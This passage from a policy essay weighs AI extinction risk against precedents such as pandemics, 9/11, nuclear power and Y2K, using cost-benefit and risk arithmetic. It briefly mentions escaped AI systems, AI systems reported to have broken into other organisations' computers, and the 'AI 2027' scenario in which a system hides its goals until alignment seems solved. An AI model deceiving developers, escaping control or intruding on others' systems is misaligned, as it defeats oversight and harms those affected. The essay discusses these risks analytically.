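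It also makes a mistaken precaution much more expensive. Suppose a one-year delay in AI cost the United States 1 percent of its output, or about $290 billion. At $10 million per American life, the delay would pay for itself only if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least about one in 12,000. That is almost thirty times the reduction needed to justify the $10 billion safety budget in the earlier example. The delay could also lead to deaths. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that a ban on advanced AI might block tools that could protect people from new viruses, for instance by speeding up vaccine development.

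The pandemic precedent therefore fits emergency planning for AI better than it fits limits on development. Choosing a lead agency and rehearsing how to shut down an escaped AI system are inexpensive tasks that attract little attention, like the work left unfinished after Exercise Cygnus.

In *Regulate or die!*, the medical historian Mark Honigsbaum (2026) suggests a closer comparison for limits on AI development. He likens the warnings about AI to the dispute over "gain-of-function" experiments, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. The researchers hope to learn how to stop a pandemic, but critics fear that the work will start one. The American government stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014 and allowed funding again, with a review process, in 2017. So governments can restrain research before a disaster. But the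 experiments involved a few laboratories that depended on public grants, and a government can stop research it funds far more easily than it can stop a trillion-dollar industry.

Another difference is that warnings about pandemics came mostly from scientists, public health officials and intelligence agencies, while many of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who build it. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball complains that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that its claims to produce something so powerful add to its mystique. Véliz also suspects that some of the talk is marketing. But an employee who resigns over the danger, as Coxon did, gives something up. Pandemic warnings drew similar suspicion in 2010, when European politicians suggested that drug companies had influenced the WHO. A speaker's motives are a reason to check a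 warning, but they don't show that it is false.

### Precedents other than pandemics

People may think of pandemics when they discuss AI because one happened recently. Slovic and colleagues would call this availability, and it can distort the choice of a precedent as easily as an estimate of deaths. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, makes a related argument that equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack is misleadingly simple and encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race dangerous. A fairer test would include hazards that governments took seriously as well as pandemics, which they neglected before COVID-19.

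Terrorism before September 2001 looks like pandemics before 2020. American officials had plenty of warning, including an intelligence briefing for the president that August about Osama bin Laden's wish to strike inside the country. The attacks killed almost 3,000 people. The government then created a new department, took over airport screening and went to war in Afghanistan. In 2011 Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated that the extra spending on domestic security alone had exceeded $1 trillion in a decade. At $10 million per life, that spending would have had to save about 10,000 people a year to be justified, the equivalent of preventing more than three such attacks annually. Attacks also destroy property and frighten survivors, so counting only lives is a little harsh on the spending, but overreaction seems likely.

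Nuclear power supports the critics more directly, because governments restrained a profitable industry built on a new technology that people dreaded. The United States licensed reactors from the 1950s, long before any serious accident at one of its commercial plants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which caused no immediate deaths, regulators tightened the rules. No company completed an American reactor ordered after 1978 until 2023. Fear was one reason, but costs were also already rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. Coal plants met some of the demand instead, and their pollution kills far more people for each unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

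Nuclear power shows that governments can restrain a lucrative technology, perhaps too much. But it differed from AI because utilities had another way to make electricity, and a reactor is a large building that its neighbours can oppose. A company can train an AI model in one country and sell access to it in many others, and rivals abroad will take its customers if it stops.

The year-2000 computer problem is the clearest case of preparation for something that had never happened. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so some systems would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Sceptics point out that countries that spent much less also had few failures. Defenders reply that those countries used fewer old systems and benefited from software that others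 had repaired. Both may be right, in which case the repairs were necessary but some of the money was wasted.

People prepared for the Y2K bug because it had features that pandemics and AI catastrophe lack. It had a fixed date and an obvious mechanism, and engineers could test a bank's computers by setting their clocks forward. A bank that repaired its own software also kept most of the benefit, unlike a country that pays for disease surveillance abroad.

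| Hazard | Had it happened before? | What precaution required | Who bore the cost | Response before the first modern disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Yes, repeatedly | Supplies, staff, plans | Taxpayers | Too little |
| Mass terrorism in the US | Smaller attacks | Intelligence, airport security | Taxpayers, travellers | Too little |
| Nuclear power accidents | No | Limits on an industry | Utilities and their customers | Licensing from the start |
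| Year-2000 problem | No | Repairs by a fixed date | Mostly those at risk | Extensive, perhaps too much |
| AI catastrophe | No | Plans, and perhaps limits on an industry | Taxpayers, AI companies and their customers | Some laws, few emergency plans |

Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that societies don't always neglect hazards they haven't experienced. Preventing an AI catastrophe is harder to justify than the year-2000 repairs were, because the catastrophe has no set date, its mechanism is uncertain, and other countries would share the benefit of prevention. But the hazard resembles nuclear power in being new, dreaded and the product of an industry, so strict regulation is a real possibility, particularly after an accident.

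### Neglect followed by a strong reaction

Governments can neglect a hazard and later overreact to it. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a 2020 essay on what the pandemic implied about existential risks ("X-risks"), acknowledges that governments prepared badly and acted slowly. But it notes that many pessimists, including its author, were also wrong because they underestimated how strongly people would react once the danger was close.

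On 1 March 2020 one contributor to the same online community, Wei Dai, predicted that between 190 million and 760 million people would die. A few months later the forecasting firm Good Judgment put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at 1 percent. Behavioural scientists advising the British government were almost certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected. The pessimists were wrong partly because early data suggested that 10 to 20 percent of infected people would need hospital treatment, while a later estimate was 4.4 percent. That doesn't explain why they also misjudged how many people would catch the virus, or which measures governments would take.

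The essay calls the reaction the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, after a joke in a Terry Pratchett novel that roughly means "we who are about to die don't want to". When cases rise, people stay at home and governments impose rules, and when cases fall, both relax. This tends to hold the number of people each patient infects, known as R, close to one. Without any reaction, R for the coronavirus was about 3 or 4. At an R of 3, a thousand infections lead to 59 million in the tenth round of transmission, if enough people are left to infect. At an R of 1 there are still a thousand in that round, and at 0.7, roughly what European lockdowns achieved, there are 28.

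The later record mostly supports this. According to Antena 3, only about a third of Americans had caught the virus when mass vaccination began in December 2020, largely because of hurried efforts to slow its spread. The reaction still came too late to save hundreds of thousands of Americans. South Korea and Taiwan seem to show that planning makes such a reaction more effective.

This is a reason to doubt the gloomiest version of the precedent for AI. If an AI system caused visible harm on a limited scale, governments and companies would probably act. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work after their systems broke into other organisations' computers. But the essay warns that such reactions can't help where safety depends on planning ahead. People could respond to COVID-19 because it unfolded over months and they could track cases daily. In "AI 2027", the system waits until "it looks like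 alignment was solved" (its developers believe it shares their goals), so people would have no equivalent of rising case numbers to respond to.

A government that reacts late is also likely to react clumsily. It may copy what worked in the last emergency or reward whoever has a proposal ready. Lind's fear of rushed regulation and Friedman's fear of improvising during a crisis both support working out in advance what a government would do and when it would stop.

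### Why the precedent leaves the odds open

The pandemic precedent does not show how likely an AI catastrophe is. Governments ignored experts' warnings before the pandemic, but they also ignore warnings about things that never happen, and rightly. Inaction is therefore very weak evidence of whether a warning is true, although people sometimes cite it as a reason to think the warnings about AI are probably true.

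The record of how societies respond does matter for one part of the estimate. Let q be the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe if nobody took precautions, and v the chance that precautions would prevent it. The overall risk is then

q × (1 − v).

Optimists often assume a high v. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who reasoned before the pandemic that Americans would be willing to pay trillions of dollars to avoid one percentage point of extinction risk, so something would have to go "wildly wrong" for them to let it happen. The pandemic record is a good reason to lower v. Reducing v from 90 to 50 percent raises the overall risk from 2 to 10 percent if q is 20 percent, and from 0.01 to 0.05 percent if q is 0.1 percent. The risk rises fivefold in both cases, but the precedent has no bearing on q.

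Arguments about q have to be about AI. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote "AI 2027", has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker, who has been sceptical of such scenarios since at least 2018, thinks this is far too high. They disagree about things like what intelligence is and whether a very capable system would want to harm anyone, and the history of pandemic preparedness can't resolve those disagreements.

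A claim that a risk is neglected requires some estimate of that risk, though not necessarily a high one. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 0.005 percent a year. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is about 400,000 expected deaths a year, more than half of Fan and colleagues' estimate for influenza pandemics. The same calculation for the nine forecasters' 30.5 percent gives about 7 million, assuming that half of humanity dies. If Véliz is right that such forecasts reveal little about the world, neither total deserves much trust. But anyone who uses the superforecasters' low figure to dismiss the danger must also accept that it implies an expected loss of life on the same scale as the one governments neglected before 2020.
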